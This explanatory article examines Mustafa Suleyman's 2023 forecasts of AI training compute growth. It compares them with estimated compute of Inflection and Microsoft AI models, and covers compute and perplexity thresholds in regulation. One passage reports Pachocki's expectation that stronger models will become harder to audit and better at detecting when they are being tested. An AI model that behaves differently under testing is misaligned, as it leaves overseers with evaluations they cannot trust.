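# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 forecast of AI models 1,000 times larger than GPT-4 within five years

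## What Suleyman predicted in 2023

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Suleyman left Google in 2022 to start Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Inflection was a public benefit corporation with about 30 employees when it launched its chatbot, Pi, according to *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*. In September 2023, Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the benefits and dangers of AI and synthetic biology.

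While promoting the book, Suleyman repeatedly forecast how fast AI companies would scale up the training of their models. In the shortest version, he said they would soon train models 1,000 times larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. But the multiples and deadlines he gave varied widely between interviewers.

### Training compute and the size of GPT-4

Size here means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that hardware does each second. The compute used to train a model depends on the chip cluster's speed in FLOP/s and how long the developer runs it.

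Developers often keep the total to themselves, so outsiders estimate it. One method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and the active ones are those it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word). The 6 is the sum of about two operations per active parameter to read a token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.15e23 FLOP, or 315 followed by 21 zeros.

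The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 3.12e14 FLOP/s, would run at about 2.5e18 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation and take about 97 days to do that much computation. OpenAI never published the real figure. When Inflection announced in March 2024 that one of its models had needed only a fraction of GPT-4's training compute, the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *8th March 2024*, remarked that he hadn't been aware the number was public. An error in the estimate would change the absolute size of each of Suleyman's targets but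 not the growth rates, which depend only on the multiple and the time allowed.

### The statements, from summer to October

The earliest version of the forecast, from the summer of 2023, concerned Inflection's own plans to train models 10 times and then 100 times larger than GPT-4 over 18 months. Rob Wiblin raised it in early September, the week the book came out, when he interviewed Suleyman for the 80,000 Hours podcast and put to him a question that listeners kept submitting. In Wiblin's paraphrase, Suleyman thought Inflection might do a training run "10x or 100x larger than the one that produced GPT-4" within 18 months. Suleyman did not dispute this and replied that a training run at that scale was not dangerous in itself.

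The paraphrase is loose on two important points. "Might" makes it a possibility rather than a forecast, and "10x or 100x" covers outcomes that differ by a factor of ten.

Suleyman had been firmer earlier in the same conversation, while arguing that companies should not keep open-sourcing every new generation of models. He was worried about models two to four orders of magnitude (100 to 10,000 times) beyond those of the day, and he thought they were close. He said models would be "1,000x larger than they currently are in the next three years". He added that "even at Inflection", with the compute it had, models would be 100 times larger than "the current frontier models" in 18 months. A frontier model is one of the most capable or most heavily trained at a given date, which in September 2023 meant GPT-4 above all. Although Suleyman said "we" in the three-year forecast, it is clear from the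 word "even" that he was contrasting the whole field with his own company, so the 1,000x forecast was about the field.

Within days the three-year figure was a headline, in Future Timeline's *AI training models will be "1,000x larger in three years"* (2023).

Suleyman gave a slower version of the forecast the same month, in a debate with the historian Yuval Noah Harari staged by The Economist. The moderator chose the five-year horizon by asking him to describe the world of 2028. Suleyman answered that in the next five years "the frontier model companies" would train models "over 1,000 times larger than what you currently see today in GPT-4". This was the same multiple he had given Wiblin, with two more years to reach it. However, the word "over" makes it a minimum, and he may simply have been giving a round number he was sure of.

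On 12 October 2023, Suleyman spoke at the Economic Club of New York (2023), again about the next five years, and said models would be "four or five orders of magnitude larger" than GPT-4, which he explained as 10,000 times or more. He said people could predict this "with very high certainty", stronger language than he had used for any of his earlier, smaller figures. He also promised that Inflection would produce "a GPT5" in the spring of 2024, ten times larger than "the previous model", but did not make clear whether he meant GPT-4 or Inflection's own last model.

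Suleyman made these predictions in spoken remarks during a book tour, some of them quickly (Wiblin had only an hour), and attached no probabilities to them. It would be a mistake to read each as the product of a separate calculation, but they were specific enough to check.

### Why "larger" means compute

A reader in 2023 could easily have taken "larger" to mean more parameters, since people usually described a language model's size that way. Future Timeline presented the three-year forecast alongside the parameter counts of existing models, and speculated that the growth might let users enter a bookshelf of text as a prompt.

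Suleyman was measuring the size of models by compute. In the debate at The Economist, straight after the 1,000x forecast, he said that new capabilities tend to appear with each new order of magnitude, "that is 10x more compute used". In New York he described each generation of models as ten times larger "in terms of computational consumption". When Wiblin asked whether people would be amazed by models with 100 times GPT-4's compute, Suleyman answered in terms of "total training FLOPS".

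He also expected the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability to fall. He told 80,000 Hours that developers were getting abilities like GPT-3's from models of 1.5 or 2 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the original's 175 billion. Such models were much cheaper to run, though the compute needed to train them had not fallen by much. He expected this trend to continue for three to five years, so he must have meant something other than parameter count when he predicted models 1,000 times larger.

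He was less careful with his measurements. He told the Economic Club of New York that GPT-4 took 10 times the compute of GPT-3 and 100 times that of GPT-2. By the estimates above, GPT-4 took about 67 times the compute of GPT-3. His figure is also inconsistent with what he told Steven Bartlett on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcribed as *AI is becoming more dangerous*), where he said that Inflection's biggest language model used "10 billion petaflops". By a petaflop he meant a million billion calculations, so the model used 1e25 FLOP, a little under half the estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 had used only ten times the compute of GPT-3, or about 3e24 FLOP, it would already have been well behind Inflection's model when Suleyman was still talking about overtaking GPT-4. His "10x" per generation is best read as a slogan, and 2.1e25 FLOP is the better baseline for his forecasts.

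### What the extra compute was supposed to bring

Suleyman cared about the multiples because he expected each tenfold increase to bring a new ability. He told The Economist that in the five years to 2028 this would be planning "over multiple time horizons". A model would generate a sequence of actions over time rather than a single piece of text. It would phone people to negotiate, call on other AI systems and use other companies' software.

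His test for this, which he called the modern Turing test, was whether an AI given $100,000 could research a market, design a product, have a manufacturer make it and collect the revenue, over about three months. He thought that by 2028 an AI would quite likely do most, but not all, of this by itself. He defended an earlier date to Wiblin, saying it was plausible that within two years an AI could turn the $100,000 into $1 million, with "minor human oversight" for steps such as registering the company and managing the bank account.

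In New York he said models would carry out strings of consistent actions towards an abstract goal within "the next two orders of magnitude", which means by about 100 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1e27 FLOP. In the same talk he expected models to start using tools, making phone calls and sending emails within two years.

He also expected more compute to make models better behaved. He told 80,000 Hours that developers had been able to constrain models better as the models grew larger, even though people had said after GPT-3 that language models would always be toxic and biased. He called alignment, or getting a model to behave as its developers intend, one of the key abilities to emerge at each new order of magnitude. At the Economic Club of New York, he predicted that in about two years developers would largely eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact.

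Suleyman gave only a rough explanation of why more compute should do all this. He said that a model with a small compute budget can attend to only some of the possible relations between the words in its training data, while one with an unlimited budget could connect everything to everything. In practice, as the first formula suggests, a developer uses extra training compute for more parameters, more tokens or both. He was extrapolating from earlier generations of models when he predicted that this would lead to planning or good behaviour. That forecast is separate from the one about compute, because models could learn to plan with far less than 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, or fail to learn even with more.

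### How fast compute would have to grow

The versions are easier to compare as yearly growth rates. If compute must grow by a multiple M over T years, the yearly factor is M raised to the power 1/T, so 1,000x takes growth of 10x a year over three years, or just under 4x a year over five. The table uses September 2023 as the starting date, except for the New York talk, and 2.1e25 FLOP as GPT-4's compute.

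| Where he made or accepted the forecast | Whose models | Multiple and period | Growth per year | Deadline | Compute of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, in Wiblin's paraphrase | Inflection | 10x in 18 months | 4.6x | March 2025 | 2.1e26 FLOP |
| 80,000 Hours | Inflection | 100x in 18 months | 21.5x | March 2025 | 2.1e27 FLOP |
| 80,000 Hours | The field | 1,000x in three years | 10x | September 2026 | 2.1e28 FLOP |
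| The Economist | Frontier companies | Over 1,000x in five years | 4x | September 2028 | 2.1e28 FLOP |
| Economic Club of New York | The field | 10,000x to 100,000x in five years | 6.3x to 10x | October 2028 | 2.1e29 to 2.1e30 FLOP |

These rates slightly overstate the growth Suleyman's forecast required, because GPT-4 was already six months old when he spoke. Counting from its release in March 2023 lowers the rate to 7.2x a year for the three-year version and 3.5x for the five-year version, but doesn't change the order of the versions.

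The five-year version from the debate with Harari implies the slowest growth, at 4x a year, though the lower end of Wiblin's paraphrase, 10x in 18 months, is only slightly faster. Neither rate would have been unusual at the time. OpenAI's training compute grew about 4.6x a year between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, on the estimates above, and speakers at Epoch AI have put the pace of scaling at about five times a year, while expecting it to slow. Tenfold growth every year would be much faster, but Suleyman seems to have had that rate in mind. He told Bartlett that models had grown "by ten x every single year for the last ten years", from two petaflops for DeepMind's Atari-playing system in 2013 to 10 billion for Inflection's model. That is a factor of five billion, or 9.3x a year, which is close to his claim. But the comparison is between an early research system that played video games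 and one of the biggest language models of its day, and growth between those two points may differ from growth in the largest training runs.

Most of his other statements are also consistent with tenfold yearly growth. That rate gives 1,000x in three years and the top of the New York range in five. In two years it gives the 100x he wanted for strings of actions, which is also when he expected models to begin using tools. The 100x in 18 months at Inflection is faster than even this rate, which would give about 32x.

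The forecasts are compatible, because a model that met the three-year version in 2026 would also meet the five-year one. But the five-year forecast could come true even if the three-year one failed. If compute grew 4x a year, models would reach about 8 times GPT-4's compute by March 2025 and 63 times by September 2026. The second figure is a sixteenth of what Suleyman had told Wiblin to expect by then, but the same growth rate would still lead to 1,000x in 2028.

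## How he used the forecast to argue for regulation

Suleyman cited the 1,000x figure in his 80,000 Hours interview to argue that companies shouldn't publish the weights of every new frontier model. Weights are a model's learned numbers, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission. Wiblin had asked him what he thought of Meta publishing the weights of its Llama models, most recently Llama 2 in July 2023.

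### The argument

Suleyman argued, roughly, that developers would soon train much larger models, and that some of their abilities, such as persuading people and acting in the world, would be dangerous in the wrong hands. If developers kept publishing model weights, small groups and even individuals would get these abilities too, which he compared to giving them the power of a state. He thought social media had already done something similar by giving anyone the reach of a newspaper without the accountability. He concluded that the debate about limits had to happen before the models arrived.

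The forecast supplied the date in Suleyman's argument. He told 80,000 Hours that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least the next five years. If the frontier reached 1,000 times the size of GPT-4 in September 2026, anyone could download a model that large by about 2028 or 2029, and slower growth would only delay the problem.

Suleyman was mostly worried about misuse. He thought the risk of a model escaping human control was about ten years away, though autonomy or the ability to retrain itself could bring it forward. His main example of misuse was a model that guides someone through making a biological or chemical weapon, telling them where to get the tools and what to do when something goes wrong in the lab. But he pointed out that much of this knowledge was already on the web, so a release should be judged by how much risk it added. He thought Llama 2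 added no significant risk and was glad it had been released.

Suleyman's three-year forecast is hard to reconcile with his statement to Wiblin in the same interview that a single training run costing $10 billion was at least five years away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so a run 1,000 times larger would have cost over $100 billion at 2023 prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, which would reduce the cost to about $30 billion after three years.

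### What he wanted governments to require

In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Wiblin asked which commitments should become law, and Suleyman began with "scale audits", which would require a company to disclose the size of its latest model. He also wanted a framework for harmful capabilities, to stop models from making it easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or ordinary bombs.

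Suleyman also proposed keeping AI models out of electioneering. He thought a chatbot should not say whom it would vote for, or even explain the difference between two candidates. He accepted that voters would lose some useful information and that people would use open models for campaigning anyway. He still wanted the big providers to forbid electioneering in their terms of service, to make it a little harder and perhaps a little taboo.

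Suleyman thought academics were a poor choice to do the auditing because a researcher with inside access might later take a job with a competitor. He preferred the kind of security consultants that companies pay to break into their own systems. They have a commercial reason to keep secrets, and could still say publicly whether a company met a standard.

He used the forecast to argue that open release was an urgent issue, but he proposed no specific rule for it. Someone had told him that limiting open release would be like trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands, and he called this "a very good rebuttal". He insisted only that people had to discuss the issue.

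*The Coming Wave* goes further and argues for containment, meaning the ability to control a technology, limit it and if necessary shut it down. Its proposals include audits, an Apollo-style programme for technical safety research and using choke points to slow development. Wiblin quoted its case for "buying time, slowing down, giving space for more work on the answers".

Chips are a choke point because few companies can make the best ones. In 2023 Nvidia designed most of the chips used to train frontier models, TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplied TSMC's key machines. The United States had already taken advantage of this in October 2022, when it imposed export controls on China that Suleyman called "a declaration of economic war". He doubted the controls had achieved much so far. Nvidia was selling Chinese companies the H800, a weakened version of its H100.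 He estimated that this slowed them by 30% to 50%, which they could make up by buying more chips. He expected losing the next generation of chips to hurt them far more.

### The objections and his replies

Wiblin asked how Suleyman could call for slowing down while building one of the largest supercomputers in the world. Suleyman said the main threat was the spread of powerful models to everyone, not Inflection's planned training run. He also argued that the commercial and geopolitical incentives were so strong that others would build the models even if Inflection did not. Taking part, he said, had given Inflection a place in discussions like the one at the White House, where it could push for safety.

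The claim that others would build the models anyway is the weakest of these arguments. Every leading company can make the same claim, and if they all act on it, they create the race they say they can't prevent. Suleyman also promised that Inflection would step back from autonomy and self-improvement when the time came, but it is unclear what that would achieve if one company's restraint makes no difference.

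His point about the training run is more plausible, but if a very large run isn't dangerous, a regulator can't judge from a model's size alone whether the model is dangerous. Scale audits would be more useful as an early warning, helping governments decide which models to test before release.

Critics in the open-source community objected that limits on open release would protect companies like Suleyman's, and he largely accepted this. He said he had "a bit of a total conflict of interest", because he had raised a great deal of money to build closed models and was now arguing against the cheap, open alternative. He still thought he was right, and hoped that people without his stake would make the case. Wiblin, who did not run an AI company, said he agreed with him.

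### Compute thresholds in law

Governments soon adopted something close to the scale audit. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 1e26 operations, including how they secured it and how it performed in safety tests. That threshold was a little under five times the compute used to train GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed the threshold, came out the following month.

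The European Union set a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of new models above that threshold to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It exempts open models from some of its other duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers can still publish the weights of models that do, so the Act does not go as far as the limits on open release that Suleyman wanted.

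California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, returned to the threshold of 1e26 operations and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It makes the largest developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with weapons. The law addresses many of the same risks as Suleyman's framework for harmful capabilities, but it relies on disclosure and has no outright ban. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also passed frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

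A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 1e25 FLOP by about mid-2025, with another 22 that it could not rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the higher threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projections ranged from 10 to 80 for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030, depending mostly on how much companies invested and how many kept up with the leaders. Even at the low end, regulators would have dozens of models to follow by the end of the decade unless they raised the threshold.

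### How well compute tracks capability

These laws rely on the same premise as Suleyman's argument, that a model's training compute is a good guide to what it can do. Decent evidence supports this for models of similar age and type. Epoch AI tested it by estimating models' compute from their benchmark scores and comparing the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small when the models' compute differs by factors of ten or a hundred. But Epoch AI did not test reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the relationship between compute and scores might differ for them.

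Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year.

Better training methods also weaken the link between raw compute and a model's abilities. Epoch AI has estimated that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, becomes about three times more efficient each year, so a developer can match last year's result with a third of the compute. Combined with the growth in raw compute, this means effective compute grows about 15x a year. At that rate, effective compute passes 1,000x in just over two and a half years, while raw compute takes nearly four and a half. Suleyman was forecasting raw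 compute, so the faster figure does not show that his three-year deadline was achievable, but it may better indicate when the abilities he feared would arrive.

The multiplication is rough. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help a lot in large training runs but little or not at all in small ones. A developer working far below the frontier may therefore see much less than a threefold gain.

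The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has grown faster than raw compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and tracks the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026 it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. That is tenfold growth a year, the rate Suleyman had expected of compute. Task length and compute are different quantities, and there is no reason for them to grow at the same rate, but someone tracking only compute would have seen fivefold growth a year.

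*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reported a statement by Anthropic in December 2026 that is awkward for compute thresholds. The company said that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and many had used considerably less. Some of these models had pushed the frontier of capabilities. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's very largest models could still be above the line. But a model below it is not a frontier model under California's definition, however capable it is. backslashN worried about what this meant for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. The same worry applies to using chips as a choke point, because controlling large clusters would delay a dangerous model less if a smaller cluster is enough to train one.

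### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different yardstick on 22 November 2026. He proposed that developers track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The usual calculation takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next and averages the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

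where N is the number of tokens. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while more recent models are below 0.8, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 was on average about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely options.

Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, along with models that are harder to audit and better at detecting when they are being tested. He wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone might be a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

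Perplexity is a clearly better measure than compute in one respect, because it improves when training methods do. But it doesn't measure what a model learns after pre-training through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training score but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models became far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

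Comparing companies is also difficult. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that this makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring perplexity per character would fix most of this problem.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own curve and welcomed shared measures, but warned that a limit on pre-training loss (another name for log-perplexity) might lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or to spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

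Suleyman had asked for a simpler kind of disclosure in 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection disclosed its computing capacity so that outsiders could estimate the size of its training runs, and that Google DeepMind should declare how many FLOP it used to train Gemini. Anthropic's ceiling of 1e26 FLOP is a similar disclosure, but it covers most rather than all of the year's models and gives no figures for individual models.

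## What Inflection and Microsoft AI trained under him

In September 2023, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection had 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips training models and would have 22,000 by December. He said people could work out from this what the company would be able to train by the following spring and summer. He also said Inflection was adding 1,000 to 2,000 chips a month. At that pace it would have had at most about 14,000 by the end of the year, so either a much larger delivery was due or one of his figures was wrong.

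### What 22,000 chips could do

An H100 has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which most developers then used for training. At 40% utilisation, the share assumed earlier for GPT-4, the full cluster would run at:

22,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 = 8.8e18 FLOP/s

That is about 7.6e23 FLOP a day, or 7.6e25 in 100 days, which is 3.6 times GPT-4's training compute. A model with ten times GPT-4's compute would take about nine months to train, and one with 100 times would take about seven and a half years.

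Suleyman had promised the 100x model within 18 months, "with the compute that we have". If the whole cluster had trained a single model from December 2023 to March 2025, it would have used about 16 times GPT-4's compute. Reaching 100 times by then would have taken six times as many chips, or about 133,000. In practice, developers rarely train one model for that long, because better chips and methods overtake it. Suleyman seemed to assume a limit of about six months when he told Wiblin he couldn't see how anyone would fit $10 billion of training into that time. Six months on the full cluster would have provided 6.6 times GPT-4's compute.

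Lower-precision arithmetic would have sped up training, since an H100 can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At the same utilisation, the cluster could have reached ten times GPT-4 in four and a half months, and 100 times in just under four years. These estimates are optimistic, because developers usually keep the more delicate steps of training in higher precision. The lower end of Wiblin's paraphrase, 10x in 18 months, was therefore quite feasible on the hardware Inflection expected to have, but the upper end was not.

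Suleyman had also said that 22,000 H100s would be about three times more compute than OpenAI used to train all of GPT-4. Critics at the time objected that this confuses a rate with a total, like confusing watts with watt-hours. They were right about the units, but the figure was reasonable. On the estimates used here, Inflection's cluster would have been about 3.5 times as fast as the one that trained GPT-4, so it would have done roughly three times the computation if it ran for as long. The mistake matters more for the 100x promise, because someone who thinks of a cluster as a fixed amount of compute can easily overlook how many years the training would take.

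### The models Inflection released

Inflection announced its first large model, Inflection-1, in June 2023 and called it the best in its compute class, which it defined as models trained with no more compute than Google's PaLM. Google trained PaLM's 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, so the limit was about 2.5e24 FLOP, an eighth of GPT-4's total. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection-1 beat GPT-3.5, PaLM and the first version of Anthropic's Claude on most public benchmarks, and that a much larger training run was under way.

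That run produced Inflection-2, which the company announced in November 2023. Inflection said it had used 5,000 H100s and about 1e25 FLOP, with some of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision. At the speed assumed above, 5,000 chips would do that much computation in about 58 days. The total matches the "10 billion petaflops" that Suleyman had given Bartlett. It is only about half of GPT-4's compute, although two months before the announcement he had told Wiblin, "We're training models that are bigger than GPT-4, right?" He may have been describing what the hardware would soon make possible, but no model that Inflection announced while he ran it was bigger than GPT-4.

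Inflection-2.5 followed in March 2024. Inflection said it came close to GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute, or about 8.4e24 FLOP on the usual estimate of GPT-4's compute. This is slightly less than the figure for Inflection-2, but both numbers are rounded, and they would match if GPT-4 had taken 2.5e25 FLOP. Inflection may have improved its existing model rather than trained a larger one from scratch.

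In New York, Suleyman had promised "a GPT5" for that spring, ten times larger than the previous model. If he meant ten times GPT-4, Inflection-2.5 fell short by a factor of about 25. Its efficiency was more impressive, since a company with a few dozen staff had nearly matched the leading model of a year earlier with less than half the compute.

### How Inflection ended as a frontier developer

Inflection was well funded for its size. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, bringing its total funding to about $1.5 billion. But on 19 March 2024, less than two weeks after Inflection-2.5 came out, Microsoft hired Suleyman to run a new consumer division called Microsoft AI. Simonyan became the division's chief scientist, and most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff went with them.

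Microsoft did not buy Inflection. According to news reports, it paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Regulators questioned whether this was effectively an acquisition. In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring the team and licensing the technology counted as a merger it could review. It cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation because it found Inflection had not been a strong competitor.

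Inflection itself presented the change as a new strategy. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, it moved from offering a free chatbot to selling customised models to businesses. That November, White said the company would no longer compete to build the next generation of AI models. The forecast for Inflection had therefore failed well before its March 2025 deadline.

Inflection's reasons for giving up so soon have to be inferred, but the cost of training was probably one of them. Training a model 100 times larger than GPT-4 takes about 1.5 billion hours of H100 time at 40% utilisation. Even at $2 an hour, a low price for 2023, that is $2.9 billion, nearly twice what Inflection had raised. It could have afforded the ten-times model, at about $290 million, but it would also have needed a reason to expect the money back, and Pi earned little or nothing. Suleyman had told 80,000 Hours that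 Inflection was "not an AGI company" and had deliberately made its product less general than its rivals'. Pi did not write code, and other companies could not build on it. Those choices may have made Pi safer, but they also ruled out the main ways that competitors were paying for larger models.

### From MAI-1-preview to MAI-Base-2

Suleyman had access to far more money and hardware at Microsoft than at Inflection, but Microsoft depended on OpenAI for its most capable models. Until the two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, its terms limited how much compute Microsoft could use to train a model of its own.

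Microsoft AI announced MAI-1-preview, its first large language model built entirely in-house, on 28 August 2025. It trained the model on about 15,000 H100s, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*, but did not publish the number of parameters or tokens. The chip count is not enough to calculate the total training compute, because nobody outside the company knows how long the training lasted. At 40% utilisation, 15,000 H100s would match GPT-4's compute in about 40 days and use two and a half times as much in 100. The cluster was about two-thirds the size of the one Suleyman had expected at Inflection by the end of 2023. Dataconomy reported that the model placed 13th for text on LMArena, a website where people vote between competing models' answers.

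Microsoft AI was much more open about its next model. Its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a reasoning model built on top of a base model called MAI-Base-1. A base model is the product of pre-training, before reinforcement learning. MAI-Base-1 is a mixture of experts, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of small networks (512 in this case) and use only a few of them (eight) for each token. It stores about a trillion parameters but has only 35 billion active ones. Microsoft AI trained it on 30 trillion tokens and then another 3.55 trillion of higher-quality text and code, so its training compute was:

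6 × 35 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7e24 FLOP

This is a third of GPT-4's compute and less than Inflection-2's. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would overstate the compute at about 2e26 FLOP, nearly ten times GPT-4's.

The Microsoft AI report also shows how far real training falls below a chip's peak speed. The company used 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s, and reached about 20% utilisation, half the share assumed for GPT-4. Communication slowed training because tokens have to travel between chips to reach the right experts. The engineers also accepted slower training so that two runs with the same settings would produce bit-for-bit identical models. At 20% utilisation, the cluster would have done 7e24 FLOP in about three weeks.

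MAI-Base-1 predicted text better than most open base models in Microsoft AI's own comparison, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, beat it on all four tests. The comparison included Gemma 4, a Google model with public weights, but no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Microsoft AI (2026) announced the much larger MAI-Base-2 on 15 October 2026 in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, and the company trained it on 50 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.4e25 FLOP, about 1.1 times GPT-4's total.

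The hardware provides a second estimate. Pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200s, as Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reported. If utilisation was again about 20%, the total was:

16,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.2 × 3.28 million seconds ≈ 2.6e25 FLOP

The two estimates differ by less than 10%, which is close given that the utilisation figure comes from the earlier model. The formula also leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, so its estimate should be slightly low. Even if the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed for all 38 days, they would have done only 1.3e26 FLOP, about six times GPT-4's total.

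| Model | Announced | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-1 | June 2023 | At most 2.5e24 FLOP | At most 0.12 |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1e25 FLOP | 0.5 |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | About 8.4e24 FLOP | 0.4 |
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| MAI-Base-1 | 2026 | 7e24 FLOP (without reinforcement learning) | 0.33 |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | 2.4e25 FLOP (without reinforcement learning) | 1.1 |

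Excluding MAI-1-preview, the size of the largest model trained under Suleyman grew by a factor of 2.4 between November 2023 and October 2026, or about 35% a year. He had forecast that models would grow tenfold each year across the field, and faster at Inflection.

Microsoft AI's designs still became more efficient under him. The company measures progress by "efficiency gain", which is how much more compute an older design would need to match a newer one's score. By this measure, the final design of MAI-Base-1 was 1.69 times as efficient as the first version the company trained on GB200s. Microsoft AI also chose to train fairly small models on a lot of text, with 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter in its main runs. A larger model trained on fewer tokens could score better for the same training compute, but it would cost more to run each time someone used it, which is a good reason for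 a company with as many users as Microsoft not to maximise size.

### What he told staff about OpenAI's compute

On the day MAI-Base-2 was announced, Suleyman told Microsoft employees that it was better than OpenAI's comparable model and had needed a quarter of the computing power, according to Ehsan's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (2026). *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays Business Insider, reports that the comparison was with the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, code-named Spud. It adds that Microsoft had tested the two models privately, and that Suleyman implied the company had special access to information about OpenAI's models.

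If the remark is accurate, OpenAI used roughly 1e26 FLOP to pre-train the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, about five times GPT-4's compute. Such estimates are rare for recent OpenAI training runs. Four times 2.4e25 FLOP is 9.6e25, and four times the hardware estimate is 1.05e26. The result is almost exactly the threshold in California's law, but it is too rough to show whether the model falls above or below it.

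The remark covers only pre-training. GPT-5.6 Sol also went through reinforcement learning, which could have added a lot to the total. The remark is also second-hand, from an internal meeting where Suleyman was promoting his own team's work. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so he had some reason not to belittle its models, but that is only weak evidence that the comparison was fair.

Suleyman was more modest in public a month later. After Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure, Suleyman disclosed that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, where lower is better. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he described this as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the claim that the two models are close in quality, but not that Microsoft's is better.

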